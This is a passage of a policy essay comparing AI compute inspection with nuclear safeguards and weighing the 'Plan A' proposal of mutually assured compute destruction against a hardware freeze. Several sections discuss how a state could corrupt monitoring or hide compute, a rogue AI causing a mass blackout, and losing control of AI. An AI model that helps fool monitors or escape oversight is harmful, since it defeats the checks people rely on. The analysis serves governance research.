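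## Whether AI can be inspected as nuclear material is

An agreement's most ambitious member determines how much cheating inspectors have to catch, but their ability to catch it depends on what they can observe. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which they can weigh. AI inspectors would mostly be counting chips, though much of what makes an AI system dangerous is in its software.

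### What nuclear inspectors count

Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares what civil nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material to check the state's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

The agency also had to decide how much missing material matters. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Timely detection means noticing that material is missing before the state could turn it into a weapon, and the agency aims to do this within about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

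Inspectors can't always meet these goals by weighing alone. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the measurements are uncertain by 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear without showing in the accounts. Inspectors therefore also need cameras, seals and permanent staff.

North Korea is an example of safeguards working. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples contained plutonium of different ages, which meant North Korea had separated it several times. The inspectors exposed the false declaration within months, but they could not make North Korea explain it. The following year North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

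Iraq is the best-known failure of nuclear inspection. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found it in order. Iraq was meanwhile working on uranium enrichment in buildings it had not declared, some of them at the research centre the inspectors were visiting. Their job was only to verify what Iraq had declared. Iraq also hid the extent of its programme from the United States and came very close to getting nuclear weapons, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

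The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it, but undeclared sites are still difficult to find. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Once the inspectors knew where to look, they confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency could only report Iran to the UN Security Council, because it has no power to impose sanctions itself.

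### What chips and electricity reveal

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Few companies make advanced chips, satellites can see large data centres and their cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power each site draws. An inspector can use this evidence to estimate the most computing a site could do.

A state would struggle to hide a training run of 10^27 operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, the run would occupy roughly 290,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

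Inspectors would find it harder to see what the chips are doing. The same data centre can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. A better training method may fit in a few pages of code, and researchers can develop it without any unusual building or purchase. Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for material, but accounting would not reveal that model weights had been copied, because the originals would still be there.

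Small gaps in the count could also matter. If there were ten million chips (an invented figure) and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete the same 10^27 run in about 290 days. In this sense, one "significant quantity" of compute is about 29 million chip-days. Unlike plutonium in a bomb, the chips could then be reused for another run.

Timely detection would have to happen during training, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and can see only the work in progress. They would catch every 100-day training run. With four times as many chips, the run would take 25 days, and inspectors would catch it only 28% of the time. Chips that kept a secure record of their past work would help a great deal, because inspectors could then detect runs that had finished between visits.

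### How a compute limit decays

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after three years a run of 10^27 operations achieves what once took 2.7 × 10^28. If it falls sixfold each year, the equivalent figure is about 2.2 × 10^29.

Estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient vary widely. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in predicting text halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that his team had put the rate at about 1.7-fold a year in 2020, and guessed that it had since risen to about 4-fold. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since better text prediction is only one kind of progress and developers can also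 improve a model after its main training run.

The next table starts from a limit of 10^27 and shows the position three years later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a run at the old limit is worth | New limit that would hold capability steady | H100-type chips for a 100-day run at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.9 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 59,000 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
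| 4 times | 6.4 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4,500 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1,300 |

At the sixfold rate, the prohibited run would draw about 2 megawatts instead of 400. An inspectorate could hold the permitted capability steady by lowering the limit, but it would have to watch many more sites, including some that look like ordinary business computing. Within a few years, satellites might be unable to pick out the sites it needs to find.

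In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that progress would soon make any fixed compute limit obsolete. They propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, and that regulators be able to act quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The panel would test models for a broad range of abilities and lower the limit when a model reached a known standard with less compute than before.

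This would work for methods that developers publish or submit for testing. A government that secretly found a better method would not disclose it, and the panel would learn of it too late. But the decay might be slower under an agreement than the table suggests. Researchers find some improvements through large experiments, and some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. A cap would reduce both kinds of progress, though nobody knows by how much.

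### When inspection gives away too much

Even if inspectors could see everything they needed, the host state might have good reasons to keep them out. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. In their theory, inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection does both, the states will not agree.

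The first requirement can be written as a condition. Let λ be the chance that a secret project succeeds within a given period, and *d* the chance that the other side notices a project that has not yet succeeded. Let *R* be the value the cheat loses if the agreement ends, *G* its gain from the new weapon and *k* the cost of the project. Ignoring the discounting of later gains, the state complies when

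(λ + *d*(1 − λ))*R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. If λ is 0.2, *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, the inspectors need a 63% chance of noticing. If *G* rises to 50, they need 88%. Now suppose that any inspection good enough to catch more than 75% of cheats would also show the inspecting side how to win a war. The first agreement is then possible and the second is not. (The numbers are invented.)

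Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, states could always find a workable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could give inspectors more access. This would answer the objection that AI is too valuable for states to limit. But in their model the parties divide a fixed total, which rules out a leader who values victory at more than that total, like the one in the previous section who valued it at 1,000. The model also assumes that enough access would reveal any cheating, which is doubtful for algorithms.

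The historical evidence is stronger on the trade-off between verification and security. After the 1991 war, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the staff who guarded him, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it treated every refusal of access as proof of cheating.

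Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open docks, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch between civil and military work, and only on-site inspectors could have checked which they were doing. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen.

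AI data centres are easy to detect but have many uses. States could probably verify a limit on their size with little intrusion, but verifying a limit on their use would require access to places that also hold company secrets, customers' data and perhaps military work. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States has already rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. Under MAIM, a state that disclosed where its data centres are would also be showing rivals what to attack.

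### Methods that reveal less

Negotiators have sometimes found a way round the trade-off. In talks on the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides settled on narrower inspections, in which a sensor at the exit of a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Some cheating might still go undetected, but both governments judged that they would catch enough of it.

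In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a rough equivalent for AI. Each chip would occasionally record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would collect the records from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run produced each fingerprint. The inspectors could check this by repeating a small part of the run on computers both sides trusted. The fingerprint itself would reveal nothing useful about the weights.

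The sample could be quite small. If a developer used 1% of its declared chips for an illegal run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. That is a much higher detection rate than most leaders in the earlier examples required. But it applies only to declared chips with honest records, and chips in a secret building would never be sampled. The method would therefore strengthen checks on what has been declared, which worked in North Korea, but do little to find what has not, which is where safeguards failed in Iraq.

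Other proposals would build the limit into the chip. One kind of chip would stop after a set number of operations unless its owner obtained a new licence. Another would exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of chips, so that nobody could combine thousands of them for a large run. Al Ramiah and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that not all such methods were ready for use, particularly those that need new hardware. The position in late 2026 looks roughly like this:

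| Method | What it shows or prevents | What it gives away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Size and place of large sites | Possible targets | Usable now |
| Register of chips and buyers | Who owns how much compute | Industrial capacity | Needs laws and cooperation more than new technology |
| Sampling of chip records | Illegal runs on declared chips | Little, if the fingerprints are secure | Needs secure chips and trials between rivals |
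| Limits built into chips | Runs above the limit | Little, but the host must trust the chip's designer | Needs new hardware, and leaves older chips uncontrolled |

A neutral inspectorate could also ease the trade-off by telling the other parties only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that states would have to trust its impartiality and competence. China would find that hard if most of the available experts came from American companies, as would the United States if the staff included Chinese officials.

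### What arms-control negotiators expect

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators in the autumn of 2026. They told Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* that they had concluded the United States and China would not sign an AI treaty on the present course. Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because ratifying it would take a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In July, according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he had said that a treaty with China would probably have to be considered. The two remarks are compatible, since he could think a treaty necessary and still expect it to fail.

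The Senate can block a treaty, but a president can make a political deal without it, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. The next president can abandon such a deal. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018, although IAEA reports found that Iran was complying, and that Iran then gradually stopped complying.

The Harrises expect the two governments to negotiate seriously only after an "AI Chernobyl". Jeremie Harris imagines a rogue AI cutting off power to 93 million people for a month and killing two million. In his scenario, Trump and Xi would then deal directly with each other, and Trump would need to be sure that China had stopped. Harris says the technology to verify this does not yet exist, so the brothers want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement in advance.

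Nuclear rivals have reached agreements after a scare before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis, after years of talks without substantive results. China had no comparable experience, which the Council thinks partly explains Chinese scepticism about arms control.

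But the crisis did not solve the problem of verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete test ban, while the US government wanted seven. Instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. That summer the two governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. If AI follows this pattern, a disaster might quickly lead to a ban on the largest training runs, which satellites and power records can reveal, but no limit on smaller ones.

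Officials who have dealt with China also describe a deeper mistrust. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that China naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap". Seth Center, who led the American delegation at Geneva in 2024, thinks the Chinese side did not take AI risk seriously then and sought an advantage. He told WVIA (*How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026) that more Chinese researchers now take the risk seriously and that China's leaders speak about safety more openly.

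The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute, published the opposite suspicion, that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. The legal systems do differ, which is a good reason not to rely on each government to police itself. It is a weaker argument against inspection, because inspection would matter most for a state whose courts and press could not expose a violation. The claim about China's intentions also fits poorly with Sullivan's account, in which China expects to be the victim of such an agreement.

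Neither the United States nor China has yet built the institutions that inspection would need. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up an American system for testing advanced models, which the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as voluntary and incomplete. In China, many agencies have an interest in AI, but none has clear authority to assess its most serious risks. The Asia Society doesn't expect a single arms-control treaty from the next one or two years of talks.

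Experience with inspection is also becoming rarer. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Its inspections had ended earlier for political rather than technical reasons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine.

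### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

These difficulties lead some critics to reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and lists the usual objections. Critics say that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations develop much of it, that experts disagree about its dangers, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably.

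Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, adds that companies release powerful AI models to the public, and that much of the harm may come later from what users do with them. Nuclear safeguards were not designed for this, because no government releases nuclear weapons to the public. Gibbons still finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against giving one person enormous power, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the heads of a few companies decide when to release their models.

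Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, considers the nuclear analogy counter-productive and prefers the international project that mapped human DNA. The genome project may be a better model for spreading the benefits of AI, but it offers little help with inspection because it did not have to stop anyone from sequencing DNA in secret.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, helps identify policies that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, we can still learn from finding out why. This is a reasonable defence of studying the nuclear record, but it does not support copying the IAEA. The review also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations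 about AI, so most of their authors presumably already thought the comparison worthwhile.

Timely detection is one idea that AI inspection can borrow from nuclear inspection. Inspectors have to find a violation before the violator can benefit from it. That reasoning is behind the one-month goal for plutonium, and it applies to AI even though the one-month figure doesn't directly. The interval between AI checks should depend on how long a dangerous training run takes, and should shrink as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a 100-day run would take less than four days on the same chips three years later. Inspectors visiting every 90 days would then have about a 4% chance of arriving during the run.

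## Deterrence inside an agreement: data centres held at risk

Detecting a violation does not stop it, as North Korea showed. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a deal that would let the parties stop violations themselves. The United States and China would each build their new data centres where the other could destroy them.

### Plan A

The proposal, called Plan A, is written as a fictional history. The two governments make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI systems would have taken over AI research, and so delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors recommend this course but do not predict that governments will take it. The AI Futures Project announced it as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

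Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, explained the plan in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would prohibit intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI much faster than people could. Developers would publish their training methods and the activity of their research data centres, but not their customers' conversations. Without secrets or sudden leaps, companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders, and they would all advance slowly together.

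Under Plan A, companies would keep building and using AI under national law, with no world regulator. Everyone would share the power to inspect, and the United States and China would each have the physical power to stop the other.

The deal restricts dangerous software but lets the stock of chips grow enormously. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, gives two reasons. Better algorithms leak to secret projects, whereas governments can count and guard chips. Plentiful compute also lets developers afford safer methods that are less efficient. But if the deal collapsed, everyone would go back to racing with far more compute than before, so the plan needs a way to get rid of the new chips.

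### How the destruction would work

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the agreement has to hold up even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Both governments declare their chips and open their data centres to inspection.
2. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border. China builds its own in Canada.
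3. Each new chip needs a regular coded message from the rival country to keep running.
4. Each side keeps some chips in "cold storage" that the other cannot reach, roughly matching what it had before the deal.
5. A side that believes the other is racing stops sending the messages and moves to seize the data centres. The staff there wreck the chips before they leave.
6. The other side does the same in return, and both are left with about as much compute as they had before the deal.

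Kokotajlo wants both the messages and the foreign sites because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Someone might hack the chips, but that would not change how far Mongolia is from the United States. The location is also meant to limit the violence. If China had to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington, a world war might follow. In Mongolia, the Americans could not expect to hold the site and would have good reason to destroy it and leave. If the sites were further from the rival, the two armies might fight over them, one side might keep its chips, or neither might attack.

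Other schemes leave data centres or plants in their owners' hands. The consultants of 1946 wanted each great power to have atomic plants on its own soil. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, a saboteur has to get at a project that its owner is trying to protect. Plan A proposes that owners give up in advance the ability to defend their data centres.

### Why the nuclear comparison is awkward

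The name "mutually assured compute destruction" compares the threat to nuclear retaliation. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this comparison implies the threat would not deter cheating. Russia refrains from attacking American cities because it expects the United States to retaliate against Russian ones. By the same logic, China would refrain from attacking American data centres, even if the United States were cheating on the agreement, because it would expect the United States to attack Chinese ones.

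| | Nuclear deterrence | Compute destruction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A secret race to superintelligence |
| The victim's position when it has to respond | Already devastated | Economy intact |
| What responding costs the victim | Little that it has not lost already | Its own new data centres |
| What happens if both sides hold back | Peace | The cheat wins, or both race |

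Suppose China discovers that the United States has started an intelligence explosion. China can carry out the threat and lose its own data centres, or it can keep them and join the race. Carrying out the threat is better for China if the harm it avoids outweighs what it loses. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Expected harm if China joins the race | Expected harm after destruction | Cost of China's lost data centres | Better choice for China |
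|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 60 | 25 | 10 | Destroy (35 against 60) |
| Late 2030s, same fears | 60 | 25 | 50 | Race (60 against 75) |
| Late 2030s, greater fear of a fast explosion | 90 | 25 | 50 | Destroy (75 against 90) |
| Late 2030s, American safety claims half believed | 45 | 25 | 50 | Race (45 against 75) |

Losing the new data centres would do more harm as the 2030s go on, because the economy comes to depend on them. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and a dividend funded by AI-driven growth supports the population. A president who gave up the data centres would cut off most voters' income. Forethought adds that destroying data centres would not be enough, since a country that still had its chip factories and robots could soon replace the data centres. Both sides would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then would make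 up most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge, and thinks they should be, because governments would threaten destruction over tariffs if the costs were low. With high costs, governments would use it only against something worse, such as a rival about to take over the world, and would handle disputes over lesser dangers through ordinary diplomacy.

This answer works well if the danger is clear and extreme, but it may not be clear. Kokotajlo himself describes a case in which a new American president favours AI, and companies that have made real progress on safety announce that they can now reach superintelligence safely. Other governments are unsure and may decide not to wreck their economies over something that will probably be fine, so the United States goes ahead. He argues that even this would be much better than today's race, because everyone would have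 had years to study the problem and the other governments would have acted if they had been really frightened.

The last point is weaker than it looks, since a government might hold back either because the danger is small or because it now stands to lose so much by acting. In the table, China tolerates any expected harm below 35 in the early 2030s and any below 75 in the late 2030s, so its restraint would become less reassuring as the data centres grew. But the added compute also makes a rival's explosion more frightening, as in the third row. The credibility of the threat depends on whether this fear or the potential loss would grow faster, which nobody knows.

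The plan looks better when judged by its effect on a leader deciding whether to cheat. In the earlier example, a leader who saw no risk of losing control would comply only if inspectors had more than a 50% chance of stopping him, assuming that a state they stopped ended up with nothing. If he would also lose an economy worth 50, the required chance falls to 33%. For the leader who values victory at 1,000, it falls only from 95% to about 90%. Suppose the other side has a 90% chance of noticing in time, an 80% chance of being able to destroy the data centres and a 70% chance of deciding to do it. The combined chance of stopping the cheat is then about 50%, which is enough to deter the first leader but far below the 90% needed to deter the second.

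### Disputes that do not justify destruction

The forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling ordinary disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning after its release, which would undermine safety tests done beforehand. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators do not. The US president telephones Xi, they threaten each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban in both countries. The essay suggests that the plan may amount to a regularly scheduled Cuban missile crisis, whereas treaties usually narrow what the parties have to fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do.

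A Plan A co-author replied in a comment on the essay that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He argued that transparency and the threat of destruction would be an improvement even if governments had to improvise everything else. That may be true once a deal is in force, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know how it could lose a dispute without having its data centres destroyed.

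A state might also use the lever for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China would lose 10 in a compute war and the United States would lose 40, a Chinese government that cared mainly about its relative position might start one. In a later comment, the critic raises the possibility of an erratic president. Nuclear powers can use radar to detect incoming missiles. The equivalent alarm for AI might be a panel of experts who disagree, so each side would find it harder to tell a justified use of the lever from an opportunistic one.

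### Dry tinder

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to wooden scaffolding filling a city that has halted a fire at its gates. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one would be about 25 times (5^2) faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 625 times (5^4) faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

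The results are sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute gives fivefold speed | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Tenfold compute gives threefold speed | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| Tenfold compute gives twofold speed | 91 days | 23 days |
| Fivefold speed, but compute cannot hurry 5% of the work | 32 days | 19 days |

The last row reflects an objection from a reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that some steps in research take a fixed time. An experiment that needs a week will still take a week with more chips. The fivefold estimate already allows for some bottlenecks, since ten times the compute gives less than ten times the speed. But extending it over four tenfold increases in compute assumes that no fixed delay becomes the limit, which seems unlikely, so the 14-hour figure is best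 read as an extreme case. Even so, every row shows a much faster explosion than the one the deal was supposed to prevent.

Besides speed, a second problem is that Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms, including those that governments then judge too dangerous to use. A cheat could use these to gain a large advantage at once. A third is that the number of companies and countries with enough chips to start an intelligence explosion would rise through the 2030s. Each would have some reason to start one first if it thought another was about to.

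A fast intelligence explosion leaves very little time to respond. Kokotajlo's Plan A would therefore put the logs of research data centres on a public website as the work was done. Rival companies and governments would read them and would have a strong incentive to raise the alarm. With only monthly audits, a party could cheat undetected for weeks.

Public logs help only if they are accurate. A state planning to cheat would first try to corrupt the monitoring system, perhaps by using millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. Forethought suggests that developers everywhere build their models to refuse such work, though it admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring also need to study its flaws. The cheating state could keep copying its model weights and new algorithms to a safe place, so that it would be ahead in the race to rebuild if its data centres were destroyed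 halfway through. It might also have disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism beforehand and have troops ready to fly in and defend the sites. Forethought would ban each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

Kokotajlo argues that about 99% of useful compute is in large sites that are easy to declare, and that a project using secret data centres with the remaining 1% would be too slow to overtake open projects. By the fivefold rule, it would be 25 times slower. He adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do it in months, which makes the present race look even worse.

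This is convincing for the first years of a deal, but hiding a fixed percentage of the world's compute becomes more dangerous as the total grows. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports another author's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5%. In 2040, that would be 50 times the world's entire 2030 stock, enough by the same rule to run a one-year explosion in about 24 days. The open projects would have much better AI by then, so the secret one might still lose. But if accounting for 99% of chips had been enough to keep hidden compute below a given amount, inspectors would have to account for 99.9% after the total grew tenfold.

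### A third power

This geographic arrangement works for two countries, but Forethought asks what would happen if Europe caught up. If Europe put some of its data centres near China and the rest near the United States, neither country could destroy them all alone. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones near China, and China could instead agree with Europe to race together. The coded messages would avoid this problem because a chip could require one from every major power, so any of them could stop the chip by withholding its message.

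The risk that someone misuses the switch rises with the number of actors who hold it. If each holder had a 1% chance every year of using it for a bad reason, the chance of at least one such use in ten years would be 18% with two holders and about 39% with five. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as saying that Plan A would let any of two to five actors "trigger a global compute winter". Buterin prefers this blunt threat to a switch whose holders could cut off people they disliked while exempting themselves.

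The host countries would gain power too. Mongolia could send its own police into the American data centres, and Russia could also reach them, since Mongolia borders only Russia and China. Kokotajlo thinks this leverage, perhaps along with part-ownership, would give small countries a reason to accept. Another reader whom Zvi quotes cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country when it was chosen because it is a soft target for the United States. Kokotajlo suggests finding another host, but few countries are both within easy reach of the United States and willing to be where a confrontation with China would begin.

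A variant called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy starts from several powers instead of two and combines MAIM's threats with the older idea of a multinational AI consortium. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would bring together most of the compute used for the most advanced AI. At first it would make decisions by a streamlined procedure like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s put the coal and steel of France, West Germany and four neighbours under one authority. Such a body could settle disputes that Plan A leaves to telephone calls between presidents. But the United States and China would have more reason to fear losing a vote than France and West Germany did, because those two governments accepted majority decisions under American protection, when neither was preparing for war with the other.

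### Whether the deal would favour China

In Plan A's numbers, China has a much larger share of compute than it has today. According to Forethought, the scenario's cold storage reflects the position before the deal.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world | China's compute relative to the American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal, and in cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% | 1 to 10 |
| In 2040 under the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% | About 1 to 2 |
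| After mutual destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% | 1 to 10 |

If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed anything, China would start the new race with half as much compute as the United States instead of a tenth, and with the same published algorithms. Forethought thinks China's industrial strength might then let it win, which would probably lead to a single global dictator. It calls this objection far from decisive because it thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Kokotajlo answers that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout.

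The same figures affect how believable each side's threat is. The United States would regain its tenfold lead if it destroyed all the new data centres. If China destroyed them, it would give up most of its gains from the deal and still face a rival with a head start from cheating. Mutual destruction therefore restrains China more than the United States. A Chinese negotiator could work this out and would probably ask for a larger share of cold storage, which Washington would have good reason to refuse.

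### Letting machines retaliate

Forethought suggests a way to stop governments hesitating over whether to strike. As the stock of compute grew, they could let very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if the systems detected a violation. The systems would not hold back to protect their country's economy or wait for a cabinet to agree. Anyone planning to cheat could no longer hope that the other side would join the race instead of enforcing the agreement.

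That would make the threat more credible, but any mistake would be irreversible. If a system checks for violations once a day and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, it has about a 31% chance of wrecking the rival's data centres by mistake within a year. For two such systems to have less than a 1% chance of doing so over ten years, each could be wrong only about once in 730,000 checks. To demonstrate that error rate statistically, engineers would need more than two million realistic trials without an error. They would have no real violations to test the system on, and an enemy would try to fool it, either to hide a violation or to provoke a strike.

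An automatic system also needs a precise definition of cheating. Governments could define exactly what counts as a missing log or a breach of a limit on operations, but a careful cheat would stay just within the rules. The dangers that most worry Kokotajlo, such as a persuasive but mistaken safety case, take judgement to recognise, so no simple trigger would catch them.

Human hesitation has been useful with nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The American and Chinese governments agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover strikes on data centres, but it suggests that both governments would be reluctant to automate such strikes.

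Automating the coded messages would be easier to defend. If the system detected something suspicious, it could withhold permission for a day while people investigated, and a false alarm would waste a day's work rather than wreck an economy. Kokotajlo's worry about threats being too easy to make applies here, since a government could invent suspicions during a trade dispute. A rule that any pause stopped both countries' chips would discourage this, because the accuser would lose computing time too. A determined cheat would try to disable the chip mechanism first, so governments would still need the exposed sites as a last resort, but they could leave the decision to attack them to people.

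### Freezing hardware instead

The 80,000 Hours interview gives the authors' estimate of a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports another co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. Its own author puts the risk that a secret project would overtake the deal, or be on course to do so, at around 20%.

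With collapse that likely, the value of the plan depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 80% in an uncontrolled race, 10% under a deal that holds, and 95% under a deal that collapses, because of the extra compute. A deal with an even chance of collapsing then carries a risk of about 53%, far below 80%. Someone more optimistic might put the three figures at 10%, 5% and 40%, in which case the deal more than doubles the risk, from 10% to about 23%. Forethought argues more generally that the extra compute hardly matters to someone who already expects disaster, but matters a great deal to someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion would otherwise happen.

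The AI Futures team has tried out the plan in about ten of its hundred or so tabletop exercises. These went better on average than the exercises that began with a race, though the organisers assumed at the start that both governments wanted a deal. In roughly two of them, the players limited compute without requiring open research and made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, AI advanced very quickly, and the players lost control of it. These results suggest that an election could end the deal without any cheating, though ten games run by the team that wrote the plan can't establish how likely this is.

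Forethought's alternative is to freeze hardware. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this deal collapsed, the racers would have no large stockpile of unused chips and would need years to build one. Forethought also argues that starting with a freeze keeps more options open, because governments could allow more chips later but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy chips already built.

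Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Better software would leak to secret projects and remain available if the deal failed. He also suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI rather than from running more copies of a familiar kind. Today's leading models do much of their reasoning in written text that people can check, but more efficient designs might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read. With plenty of compute, developers could keep using readable models even if they were ten times less efficient.

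So each plan leaves behind something that governments could not easily take back. The choice between them depends largely on whether governments would carry out the destruction, and the growing cost of doing so is a strong reason for doubt. But governments could also choose something between a freeze and a ten-thousandfold increase. A tenfold increase would allow for a safety method that is ten times less efficient. By the paper's rule, it would shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to about 73 days, which would at least give a hesitant government time to decide.

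## How joint control changes the power of those already ahead

Plan A would narrow the American lead in compute. Critics of joint control usually expect the opposite, that an agreement would make a temporary lead permanent. They argue that incumbents would write the rules, that the rules would preserve their lead, and that the lead would let them dominate everyone else.

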